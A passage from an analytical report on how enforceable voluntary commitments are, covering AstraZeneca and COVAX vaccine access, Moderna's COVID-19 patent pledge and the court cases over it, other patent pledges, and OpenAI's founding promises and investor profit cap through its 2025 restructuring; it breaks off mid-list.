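AstraZeneca did not publish its costs, so it is difficult to check whether it made no profit before November 2021. It had reportedly offered to show its accounts to the American government, but most buyers had to trust its claim. Doctors Without Borders said that the contracts could allow a margin of 20 percent and urged the company to disclose its accounts. The British government listed the value of an order for 100 million doses as £1 in its contract notice and withheld the real figure as commercially sensitive (Contracts Finder (2020)).

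Most of what the public knew about prices came from leaks and from a few buyers who disclosed their own.

| Buyer | Price per dose | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €1.78, or just over $2 | A Belgian minister posted a price list by mistake |
| COVAX, for poorer countries | At most $3 | Public agreement with the Serum Institute |
| Brazil | $3.16, including the transfer of technology | Fiocruz announced it |
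| South Africa, through the Serum Institute | $5.25 | Reported in January 2021 |

Fortune (2021) reported that South Africa was paying more than twice as much as far richer European countries, and well above the $3 cap that AstraZeneca had promised in November 2020. A South African official said the government had been told that Europe paid less because it had helped fund the vaccine's development. Such funding is a reason for a discount, but it is hard to see why it would lower a price that covers only production and distribution.

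The pattern seems to have extended beyond one country. Transparency International's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) calculated average prices for AstraZeneca's vaccine of $6.26 in high-income countries, $6.72 in lower-middle-income ones and $7.81 in upper-middle-income ones. These averages weight each contract equally, so a small order counts as much as the European Union's 300 million doses, and they cover only contracts with known prices. Costs also differed between factories. The figures show that poorer buyers could not count on paying less, though they don't prove that anyone made a profit. In 2009, by contrast, manufacturers had mostly set prices by a country's income, according to *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines*.

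Secrecy probably contributed to these prices. A health ministry that knew what the European Union paid could have asked for the same price. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, argues that confidential contracts led poor countries to pay more than rich ones for the same product.

### Two claims on the same vaccine

Contracts also hid which buyers would get doses first. In January 2021 AstraZeneca told the European Union that it would deliver less than half of the doses promised for the first quarter. The European Commission wanted vaccine from British factories to make up the shortfall, but AstraZeneca said Britain had priority under an earlier deal.

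Pangalos dates Britain's formal agreement with AstraZeneca to August 28, 2020, one day after the European contract took effect (European Commission, 2021). But he says the company and the British government had agreed the terms in May, including priority for Britain's 100 million doses. During the dispute, the Commission published a redacted version of its contract and sued AstraZeneca. They settled in September 2021.

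The shortage itself resulted from lower yields than expected, not bad faith. In April 2020, Oxford had estimated that each litre of vaccine material would yield 5,000 to 8,000 doses. Pangalos says tests between May and August indicated 1,900 to 2,500. Nobody could have known the right number when companies and governments began to negotiate. But the buyers could not see one another's contracts, so each could believe any shortfall would affect someone else.

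Britain got a contract giving it priority for doses because it had funded Oxford's research, paid in advance, and agreed to cover AstraZeneca against certain legal claims. Government representatives also sat, without a vote, on the committees that ran the project. People in poor countries relied on a public pledge and on whatever doses an international buyer could secure for them.

### COVAX and the two billion doses

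That buyer was COVAX, which the WHO and two health organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up in 2020. Rich and poor countries would buy vaccines together, and COVAX would distribute them roughly in proportion to population until each country had covered a fifth of its people. COVAX aimed to have two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached that number about two years late.

| Date | Doses COVAX had delivered |
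|---|---|
| February 24, 2021 | 600,000, the first shipment, to Ghana |
| Mid-May 2021 | 65 million, against at least 170 million planned |
| Early September 2021 | About 240 million |
| January 15, 2022 | 1 billion |
| End of 2023 | Nearly 2 billion |

Most rich countries had joined COVAX but also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often before COVAX had the money to compete. COVAX therefore depended heavily on the Serum Institute in early 2021. The institute had agreed with AstraZeneca to supply a billion doses to low- and middle-income countries, including 400 million by the end of 2020. It could not have met the 2020 deadline, because no regulator approved the vaccine until December 30.

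After India's second wave began, the Indian government blocked vaccine exports for more than six months from the spring of 2021, according to the BBC's *AstraZeneca vaccine*. Ayoade Alakija of the African Union's vaccine delivery alliance told the BBC that India had been "the only hope". The Serum Institute's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, had warned in 2020 that India might ban exports. The government, facing its own emergency, overrode the company's contracts, so the party that made the promise did not have the final decision on whether it was kept, as with the American promises on atomic energy.

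Rich countries were supposed to fill such gaps with donations. In December 2020 COVAX had published principles asking donors to give early, in large quantities, and without choosing the recipients. France sent the first shipment, of 105,600 doses, in April 2021. *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* finds that substantial deliveries began only in the second half of the year, when donor countries had largely met their own demand for two doses per adult. Britain promised 100 million doses, made its first donations in late July, and had given 30 million by early 2022. Many donated doses arrived only weeks before they expired.

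This was much the same sequence as in 2009, but the disease was far deadlier. In September 2021 several rich countries were starting to give third doses, while one person in a hundred in low-income countries had received two. Andrew Pollard, who ran Oxford's trials, told the BBC that by mid-2021 manufacturers had made enough vaccine to prevent almost all the deaths in the second half of the year, if it had gone to older people and health workers everywhere.

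Fidler predicted in 2010 that a more severe pandemic would make rich countries less willing to share vaccines. Brown and Rosier give a similar explanation for what happened during COVID-19. They mostly blame governments' accountability to their own voters, weak leadership, short-term thinking and a preference for non-binding commitments. They think limited manufacturing capacity also contributed but did not make the outcome inevitable.

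### CEPI's access terms

A funder can ask for more than a pledge because it has leverage before the vaccine exists. Governments and charities formed the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases. Under its first policy, CEPI asked companies for open data, transparent accounts showing a vaccine's true cost, and the right to take over a project if the developer failed to deliver.

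Drug companies objected to letting an outsider set their prices. Hancock reports that CEPI removed most references to price from a new policy, which Doctors Without Borders called "an alarming step backwards". CEPI replied that it had meant the first policy to be temporary and that its commitment to fair access had not changed. CEPI had thus dropped its strongest terms by the time COVID-19 arrived. It also needed the companies, which had other customers.

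The contracts are largely confidential, so deliveries are the best evidence on the remaining terms. CEPI and Gavi put $750 million into a deal with AstraZeneca for 300 million doses. By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered more of that vaccine than of any other, with over 250 million doses going to 130 countries. The vaccine did reach poorer countries in quantity, but governments donated some of those doses, so the total does not show that AstraZeneca had fulfilled its contract.

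Moderna's record is less encouraging. CEPI paid for the first trial batch of its vaccine in January 2020. Moderna later promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not agree to supply COVAX until May 2021. The agreement covered up to 500 million doses, of which 34 million were due that year. CEPI's grant was tiny compared with the billions of dollars Moderna received from the American government, which had its own claim on the doses.

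CEPI also committed nearly $400 million to Novavax, whose vaccine the WHO did not approve for emergency use until December 2021. No access term could have supplied doses that Novavax was unable to make. Across the three companies, CEPI's money seems to have secured poorer countries a share of the doses, but not early access to them.

### The case for the companies and governments

AstraZeneca can fairly say that it did more than its competitors. It was the first drug company to join COVAX. It charged about £3 a dose, a fifth of Pfizer's price, and its vaccine needed only an ordinary refrigerator. Pangalos cites an outside estimate that the vaccine saved more than six million lives in its first year of use.

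By early 2022 AstraZeneca and its partners had delivered more than 2.5 billion doses to 183 countries, nearly two-thirds of them to low- and middle-income countries. That group includes India, where most of the nearly two billion doses given by July 2022 were the Serum Institute's version of this vaccine. A large majority of the doses for low- and middle-income countries therefore never left India. They still protected people who needed them, and India might have had far fewer without the licence, but the total is a poor measure of supply to Africa.

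The company's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, defended its record by pointing to governments' export bans. He told the BBC that people look after their own families and neighbours before the rest of the world, and that "you just have to accept the reality" of the bans. He said he would choose the no-profit model again. Britain's former health secretary argued that his country's main contribution was to give others the means to make the vaccine, and that this did more good than shipping doses from Britain could have. His argument is stronger on volume than on timing. The Serum Institute alone made far more doses than Britain promised to donate, but licensing a factory in India did not help other poor countries while India was keeping the output, and those were the months when British donations would have mattered most.

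Governments can also defend keeping vaccine at home on democratic grounds, because a minister who sent scarce vaccine abroad while elderly citizens were dying would have broken a more basic obligation. That argument justifies putting people at high risk first, as Sebelius did in 2009, but it does not easily justify third doses for healthy adults.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO members tried to settle the terms before the next pandemic. On May 20, 2025, they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10 percent of their output and reserve the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices.

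The share applies to "real-time production", meaning doses as they leave the factory. This is meant to prevent a repeat of 2009 and 2021, when donors supplied themselves first and gave what was left. The contracts would also bind manufacturers directly, so the WHO would not have to wait for a health minister to release doses. But they might not stop a government from blocking exports, as India did.

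In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. The agreement would turn Indonesia's 2007 tactic into a standing exchange. It is unclear how much leverage this gives poorer countries, because companies can now design a vaccine from a published sequence without handling the virus, as Oxford did in 2020.

None of this is in force. The rules for the exchange are to go in an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, and countries can't sign the agreement until the WHO's assembly has adopted that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and agreed in July that they needed more talks (WHO, 2026). The United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, left the WHO in January 2026.

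In September the negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and how an advisory group would report. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, writes that positions were converging and that a few delegations saw no reason to rush. One of the agreement's architects warned about delay that month (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in early November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

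After two weeks of meetings that ended on November 13, the Brazilian ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefit-sharing (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The members now aim to submit the annex to the assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If a pandemic began before the agreement took effect, the WHO could use its existing contracts for influenza vaccine, but for any other disease it would have to ask for donations again.

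## Patent pledges: Moderna's promise and what courts enforce

A company that invents a vaccine can give away doses or let other companies make the vaccine. Whether they may make it usually depends on patents. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for twenty years from the application. It applies only in the country that granted it, and the owner enforces it by suing.

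A licence is permission to use a patented invention, usually given to a named company by contract and for a fee. In a patent pledge, the patent owner tells the public that it will not sue anyone who meets certain conditions. A pledge can protect companies that the owner has never heard of. But nobody signs it or pays for it, so it is often unclear whether the owner can take it back.

A pledge also covers only the part of a technology that is already public. Patent applicants have to describe their inventions, but they can keep much of their manufacturing know-how secret, and a promise not to sue does not oblige them to reveal it. Doctors Without Borders (2020) made this criticism of Moderna's pledge on the day the company announced it. Scientists at Afrigen, a South African company in a WHO programme, later set out to copy Moderna's vaccine. The pledge may have spared them a lawsuit, but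 Moderna did not help them, so they worked from published information and had a laboratory-scale version by early 2022.

### What Moderna promised and what it changed

On October 8, 2020, the American company Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the disease. It also offered to license its patents for the period after the pandemic, but did not name a price. Moderna made these promises before it had brought any product to market, while its vaccine was still in trials.

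Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that investors had begun to notice that the company's patents might apply to other companies' vaccines. Jorge Contreras, a law professor who studies patent pledges, thought Moderna's decision to make the pledge was worth explaining because the market was so valuable (*Deconstructing Moderna’s COVID-19 Patent Pledge*, 2020). One likely reason is that Moderna gave up little by making the pledge at the time. It had no sales to protect, and it had accepted billions of dollars from the American government, so suing another vaccine maker in the middle of the pandemic would have looked terrible.

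By March 2022 Moderna had made more than 825 million doses. On March 7, Moderna (2022) announced an "updated" pledge never to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies supplying 92 low- and middle-income countries, provided the doses were solely for use there. It said supply was no longer a barrier in all other countries, where it expected companies to respect its patents or take a licence on commercially reasonable terms.

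The 92 countries got a better promise than before, because the new one would not expire when the pandemic ended. But the list left out Brazil, South Africa and many other middle-income countries, which Moderna now treated the same as Germany. Under the new terms, a South African factory could make the vaccine for Kenyans, but not for South Africans, without fear of a lawsuit.

Moderna began suing Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech that August. Moderna's *Commitments and Contingencies*, from the annual report it filed in February 2026, lists cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Ireland and Belgium. Moderna sought damages for sales of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine after March 7, 2022, but did not try to take it off the market. Pfizer reported almost $38 billion in revenue from the vaccine in 2022, so even a small royalty on part of it would be a large sum.

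### How the English court read the pledge

Pfizer and BioNTech argued that Moderna's pledge protected them until May 5, 2023, when the WHO ended the COVID-19 global emergency. Mr Justice Richards gave the fullest ruling on this defence in the High Court case *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024).

Moderna first argued that the pledge had never covered Pfizer and BioNTech. It said they had started work on their vaccine in January 2020, had already signed supply contracts, and believed they were using their own technology, so its patents had not hindered them. Richards rejected this because Moderna had addressed everyone "making vaccines intended to combat the pandemic" and had acknowledged that vaccines already in development might use its patents. He added that manufacturers often cannot be sure whether they are infringing a patent.

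The two sides also disagreed about when the pandemic ended. Moderna argued that it ended country by country, as vaccine became plentiful, and had therefore ended in Britain by July 2021. Richards thought that a pandemic ending in one country at a time was a contradiction in terms. He also thought that someone reading the pledge in October 2020, when nobody knew how well the vaccines would work, would not have assumed that a good supply would end the pandemic. But the pledge did not mention the WHO, and he concluded that the pledge had no clear end. If he had to choose between 2021 and 2023, he preferred 2023.

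In the end Richards did not have to choose, because a warning about "forward-looking statements" covered Moderna's promise not to enforce its patents. American public companies routinely add such warnings to their press releases, since a 1995 law then gives them a defence if investors sue over a prediction that turns out wrong. Moderna's warning described these statements as "neither promises nor guarantees" and as reflecting only the company's current expectations. Richards accepted that this was largely boilerplate aimed at investors, but held that a reasonable vaccine maker would have read it too. Moderna had therefore kept the right to change its mind, even during the pandemic.

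Pfizer and BioNTech objected that this made the pledge pointless, because nobody would build a factory on a promise that Moderna could withdraw at any time. Richards answered that the pledge still showed manufacturers that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if asked. His reading fits the pledge's wording, but it gives manufacturers much less than Moderna seemed to be offering. It could also weaken other American companies' pledges, which routinely include the same wording, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Moderna’s U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024).

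The pledge had some legal force. Under the UK Patents Act, a company infringes a patent only if it acts without the owner's consent. Richards saw no real difference between promising not to enforce a patent and consenting to its use, because a patent is essentially a right to stop others by suing them. He acknowledged that a promise not to sue is not always consent. For example, someone who promises not to sue a neighbour for using their car has not necessarily agreed to lend it.

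Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had Moderna's consent from October 8, 2020, until March 7, 2022. Moderna did not have to give them notice before withdrawing it, so on this reasoning a manufacturer acting lawfully could be infringing the next day.

Moderna had not asked for damages for those seventeen months, but it had reserved the right to argue that damages for later sales should reflect the head start its rivals had gained.

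Whether Moderna broke its word is a separate question from whether it broke the law. It ended the pledge in richer countries fourteen months before the date Richards thought the more natural of the two. AstraZeneca had also decided for itself when to stop selling its vaccine at no profit. Moderna's best defence is that it made the pledge to remove obstacles to vaccination, and few obstacles remained by early 2022 in the countries where it sued. In Britain, 91 percent of the population had received at least one dose, and clinics had thrown doses away the previous summer. This defence is much weaker for the middle-income countries that Moderna left off its list.

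### Could Moderna take it back?

To extend their protection beyond March 2022, Pfizer and BioNTech had to show that the pledge was irrevocable. Most ways of arguing this require proof that someone relied on the promise.

| Legal doctrine | What the defendant must show | Result in the English case |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner agreed to the use | Succeeded until Moderna withdrew its consent |
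| Contract | An offer, its acceptance, and something given in return | Failed on all three |
| Waiver, in American law | The owner deliberately gave up a known right for good | Failed |
| Estoppel | The defendant relied on the owner's statement and would suffer if the owner went back on it | Dropped before trial |
| Implied licence | The owner's conduct gave permission by implication, and the defendant relied on it | Dropped before trial |

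Pfizer and BioNTech admitted they had not relied on the pledge in making their vaccine, so they dropped the last two arguments and concentrated on contract and waiver.

Richards applied the contract law of Massachusetts, where Moderna has its headquarters. Under that law, a person can make an offer to the whole world, such as a reward for finding a lost watch, and someone can accept it by doing what the offer asks. Richards held that Moderna's small print ruled out any offer. Even if Moderna had made one, Pfizer and BioNTech did not accept it by making their vaccine, because they would have made it anyway. Similarly, someone may return a watch out of honesty, without meaning to accept the reward.

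The argument about waiver was closer. Under American federal law, a waiver is irrevocable and is valid even if nobody relied on it. Kathleen O'Malley, a retired federal appeals judge, testified for Pfizer and BioNTech that an owner could waive its patent rights for a limited time. Moderna's expert, Donald Chisum, who writes the leading treatise on American patent law, replied that this would let companies enforce temporary promises not to sue without proving that they had relied on them, as estoppel and implied licence require. Neither side could find an American case in which such a promise had counted as a waiver.

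Richards preferred Chisum's view. He described the pledge as at most a temporary "forbearance to sue" and added that, in any case, an American waiver could not make consent irrevocable under British law.

Contreras had already proposed, in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), that courts should presume that a market relies on a public pledge, so that individual companies would not have to prove that they relied on it. The idea comes from American securities law, under which investors can sue over a false public statement without proving that they read it. But a patent owner could rebut the presumption, and Pfizer and BioNTech's admission might have been enough to do so.

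*No Take-Backs* (Contreras, 2022) called Moderna's change of position cynical and argued that its attempt to take back the pledge should fail. I find this argument more persuasive for a hypothetical company that had built a factory because of the pledge than for Pfizer and BioNTech, which had done nothing differently because of it. But even that company would have had to explain why it relied on a statement in which Moderna warned readers against "undue reliance".

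### The German and American cases

A German court reached the same date with a shorter argument. Pfizer and BioNTech did not deny using the patent but claimed they had permission until May 2023. On March 5, 2025, the court held that Moderna had revoked its permission on March 7, 2022, by issuing another press release. It found that the two companies owed damages and ordered them to disclose their prices and profits, according to the Landgericht Düsseldorf's *Patentkammer gibt Klage von Moderna gegen Pfizer/BioNTech statt* (2025).

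That decision is not final. The companies appealed, and Klos (2025), in *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*, expected the higher court to wait for the European Patent Office to decide whether the patent was valid. The office had scheduled a hearing for September 2026.

Klos describes the English case about the pledge as concluded. The later English appeals concerned the validity of the same patent, which another High Court judge had upheld. The Court of Appeal agreed with that judge (*ModernaTX -v- Pfizer and others*, 2025), and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in December 2025 (*BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others*, 2025).

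The American courts have not yet ruled on the pledge. Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in Massachusetts on August 26, 2022, over three patents. The judge paused the case in April 2024 while the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office reviewed two of them, and it was still on hold in mid-2026, according to Big Molecule Watch's *Vaccine Patent Litigation*. In March 2025, the office found the claims it reviewed unpatentable. Moderna appealed, and *A return to normalcy*, a 2026 overview of vaccine patent disputes, lists the appeal as undecided. Pfizer and BioNTech did not challenge the third patent at the office. If the case resumes, the court may have to decide whether the pledge was an implied licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna’s mRNA Patents Unpatentable*.

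Moderna also lost a second European patent. The European Patent Office revoked it in 2023, and one of its appeal boards upheld the decision in *T 0201/24 (Coronavirus vaccine/MODERNA) of 27.01.2026* (2026). Some of the patents Moderna promised not to enforce were therefore probably worthless. The pledge could still have been useful in 2020, when nobody knew which patents would survive and a manufacturer might have hesitated to risk a lawsuit.

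Moderna has since tried to benefit from such a promise itself. CureVac, a German company that BioNTech bought in December 2025, sued Moderna in April 2026 over ten patents. In its response, Moderna accuses CureVac of breaking a promise not to assert patents, according to ip fray's *Moderna calls itself the “true innovator” in response to CureVac* (2026).

### Promises to standards bodies

Courts have been much more willing to enforce promises that companies make to standards bodies, the organisations that agree on common technical designs such as Wi-Fi. Before adopting a design, these bodies usually ask owners of relevant patents to promise to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that promise, an owner could wait until manufacturers had committed to the standard and then demand far more than the invention was worth, which is the same time inconsistency found in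 secret projects.

Motorola had made such promises to two standards bodies about its patents on Wi-Fi and video compression. In October 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of each finished product for each group of patents. On a $200 Xbox game console, that was $4.50 per group. Microsoft sued in Seattle for breach of contract.

The judge, James Robart, held that Motorola's assurances were binding contracts, and that Microsoft could enforce them as one of the companies they were meant to benefit. In 2013 he set the royalties on each Xbox at about 3.5 cents for the Wi-Fi patents and about half a cent for the video patents. A jury then awarded Microsoft $14.5 million, mostly for the cost of moving a distribution centre out of Germany, where Motorola had sought an order to stop Microsoft's sales. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

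Vague wording does not necessarily make a promise unenforceable. Motorola's "reasonable" was hardly more precise than Moderna's "while the pandemic continues", but Robart could work out a reasonable price from comparable licences. Motorola had also received something in return for its promise, because the standards bodies had built its technology into products around the world. It had not attached a notice saying that its assurances were not promises.

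A promise tied to a technical standard can still fail if its condition is never met. In the 2001 *Winbond* case, which Richards discussed, a patent owner had offered to license its invention cheaply and put it in the public domain if a standards body adopted it. The body did not adopt it, so the owner remained free to sue.

### IBM, Tesla and the Open COVID Pledge

Some companies have written their pledges much more carefully than Moderna did. In January 2005 IBM promised not to assert 500 listed patents against open-source software (programs whose code anyone may inspect and reuse). IBM called the commitment legally binding and made it irrevocable except for anyone who sued over open-source software.

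Five years later IBM was in a dispute with the French company TurboHercules, which offered a version of Hercules, an open-source program that lets ordinary computers run software written for IBM's mainframes. TurboHercules asked which of IBM's patents the program might infringe. In March 2010 IBM sent a list of 173 patents and applications, including two of the 500 patents it had pledged. Critics accused IBM of breaking its pledge. IBM replied that it stood by the pledge but questioned whether TurboHercules qualified for it.

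IBM never sued, so it did not break the literal promise. The pledge covered software under any approved licence, whoever distributed it, and Hercules had one. IBM's doubts about TurboHercules were therefore hard to reconcile with the text. But the pledge would not have protected TurboHercules from a lawsuit, because IBM could have sued over the other patents on the list. A company that pledges a small part of its portfolio may keep enough patents to block the same product.

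Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in June 2014 that the company would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who used its technology "in good faith". Tesla later published a legal version that described the pledge as irrevocable and defined good faith. A company loses the protection if it asserts any patent or other intellectual property right against Tesla, asserts a patent against anyone else over electric vehicles, challenges one of Tesla's patents or sells a knock-off of its products.

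A start-up with no patents gives up almost nothing under these terms. A large carmaker would have to let Tesla use all its own inventions, which makes the pledge closer to an exchange than a gift. The definition still improves on Musk's announcement, because a company can check in advance what would make it lose Tesla's protection.

A group of scientists and lawyers, including Contreras, launched the Open COVID Pledge in the spring of 2020. It went further and gave companies a standard licence to adopt. Companies including Intel, Microsoft and Facebook joined, but the leading vaccine makers did not. The licence was free and covered work to end the pandemic. It would last until a year after the WHO declared the pandemic over, but no later than January 1, 2023, unless the owner extended it.

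The fixed date gave users the certainty that Moderna's pledge lacked, but it also ended the basic licence four months before the WHO declared the emergency over. The licence also excluded trade secrets, so even this more generous pledge did not give outsiders the know-how to make anything.

### Which features made a pledge enforceable

| Promise | Wording | When it ends | Who relied on it | What happened |
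|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | Written assurances, with the price left open | No early end | Companies building to the standards, including Microsoft | Courts enforced it as a contract |
| IBM | 500 listed patents | Irrevocable, except against those who sue | Open-source developers, potentially | IBM did not sue |
| Tesla | "Good faith", defined later | When the user breaks a condition | Hard to identify | Tesla kept the pledge in place |
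| Open COVID Pledge | A standard licence | January 1, 2023, at the latest | Anyone using the licence | The basic licence ran out |
| Moderna | A press release with a disclaimer | No clear date | Pfizer and BioNTech said they did not | Courts in two countries let Moderna withdraw it |

Fixed wording helps mainly by keeping the owner from reinterpreting the promise. It would not have been enough for Moderna's rivals, because even with a precise end date, the same disclaimer would probably still have let the company change its mind. A statement that the pledge was irrevocable would have helped them more.

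Having identifiable people who relied on the promise matters almost as much. Microsoft could point to products it had built to the standards and to money it had spent because of Motorola's conduct. A smaller vaccine maker could have put itself in a stronger position than Pfizer by writing to Moderna in 2020 that it was investing because of the pledge. Asking for a signed licence, as Richards suggested, would have been better still.

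Someone must also be able to take the dispute to a court that can enforce the promise. Patents are national, so one pledge can lead to lawsuits in half a dozen countries under different rules. Microsoft avoided much of this because the American court ordered Motorola not to enforce a German ruling against Microsoft. Pfizer and BioNTech had to argue about Massachusetts contract law in London, and could use the pledge there only as a defence against paying damages. Patients in a country without enough vaccine could not have used the pledge at all, since Moderna had promised only that it would not enforce its patents against other manufacturers.

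## OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, also began with a patent pledge. On December 11, 2015, its founders announced a non-profit laboratory and said that any patents it obtained would be "shared with the world". They also made a larger promise. They hoped to build AI that could do almost any intellectual task, and they wanted everyone to benefit from it. OpenAI has restated that promise several times, and each version has changed what people outside the company could expect.

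### Open research, with a private reservation

OpenAI (2015) announced that it aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders" and would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. Nobody could have sued over this, since researchers who are only encouraged to publish may decide not to.

The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced that wording on the day of the announcement. The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", which makes the original promise look less conditional than it was.

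Three weeks later, on January 2, 2016, research director Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, one of the two co-chairs, to explain why the openness should not last. He was responding to a blog essay on whether AI should be open at all. The concern was that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would allow an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind first. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, according to Internal Tech Emails. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup."

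OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued, as evidence that he had never expected the company to give away its most advanced work. Its post cut the quotation short. VentureBeat printed the full sentence, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

The safety argument was reasonable, and people outside OpenAI were making it too. But the email also shows the founders expected openness to be most useful while they were hiring, and planned to share less once they were close to success. The scientists they hoped to attract knew only the public version of the plan.

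### The Charter's narrower promise

OpenAI made its reservation about sharing research public in April 2018, when it published a charter. The charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed OpenAI to using any influence it gained over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all". But it also said that OpenAI, which was still publishing most of its research, expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

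In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Few technology developers have promised to give up so much, and the two-year test is more specific than most triggers. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to building AGI, and would settle the details case by case. If OpenAI believed it was ahead, or distrusted its rivals, it would never have to act on the clause.

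### A cap on what investors could earn

By early 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing. In 2015 they had announced $1 billion in commitments, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

In March 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investment. It capped the returns of investors and employees, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI (2019) expected it to be lower in later rounds. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". The arrangement resembled a windfall clause, a proposed commitment by AI developers to give away extraordinary profits.

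This promise was much firmer than the Charter's because it was in the investors' contracts. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The promise also required almost no sacrifice in 2019, when the company had barely any revenue and a hundredfold return was very unlikely.

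People often describe the cap as 100 times for everyone, but OpenAI negotiated it separately with each later investor and did not publish the results. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI said at the time that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps (Fortune (2019)). The actual figures came out through litigation. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers, which gives these terms:

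| Microsoft's investment | Cap on its return | Maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, 2019 | 20 times | $20 billion |
| $2 billion, 2021 | 6 times | $12 billion |
| $10 billion, 2023 | 6 times | $60 billion |

The $92 billion total matches the target in Microsoft's early 2023 planning documents, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial. According to the filing, OpenAI left the twentyfold cap out of its 2019 announcement at Microsoft's request, and neither company announced the 2021 investment. Microsoft's finance chief wrote internally that the 2019 cap was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

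The multiples did fall, as OpenAI had said they would. In 2021 Altman described the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. But the 2023 agreement let the cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. The nonprofit still had a right to everything above the cap, though the longer OpenAI took to pay its investors, the less would be left over.

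### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business and make the business a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Because OpenAI was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, it needed the attorneys general of both states not to object. Under pressure from them, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It still planned to remove the cap on investors' profits.

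Altman argued that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not now that there were many strong companies. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the restructuring, replied that the cap would matter only if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors who fought to remove it must have thought this likely. The figures support this argument. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would start to receive the excess after OpenAI had paid out $275 billion, and in March 2025 investors valued the company at $300 billion.

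OpenAI also had real difficulty raising money. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure. The economist Luigi Zingales replied that capping returns at 100 times the investment hardly limits anyone's willingness to invest, but investors in later rounds faced much lower caps and could buy uncapped shares in a competitor. According to The Fletcher School, those who invested in late 2024 had already protected themselves by arranging for their investment to turn into debt if OpenAI did not remove the caps.

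OpenAI therefore still needed money from investors and legal consent from the attorneys general after its technology worked. Each group got much of what it asked for. The investors got uncapped shares, and the attorneys general got conditions on how the company is run.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

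The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers.

The conditions appear in a memorandum signed by OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Among other things:

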